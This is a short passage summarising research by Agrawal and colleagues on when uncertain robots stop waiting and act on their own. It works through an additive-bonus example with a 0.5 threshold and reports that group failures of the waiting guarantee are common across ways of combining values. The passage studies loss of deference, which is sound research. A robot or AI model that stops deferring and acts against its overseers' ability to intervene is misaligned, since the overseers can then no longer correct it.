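Agrawal and colleagues describe the additive case as a knife edge. If running both actions brings a fixed bonus of 0.15, a robot that expects 0.4 from its own action expects it to add 0.55 when the other acts. With a standard deviation and β of 1, the threshold is 0.5, so the robot stops waiting. A robot that expects between −0.65 and 0.35 from its action still waits. After a small departure from additivity, the guarantee no longer holds for every belief, but robots well inside the threshold are unaffected. Agrawal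 and colleagues say that group failures are the norm across many ways of combining values, but they leave most of the supporting plots to an extended version.
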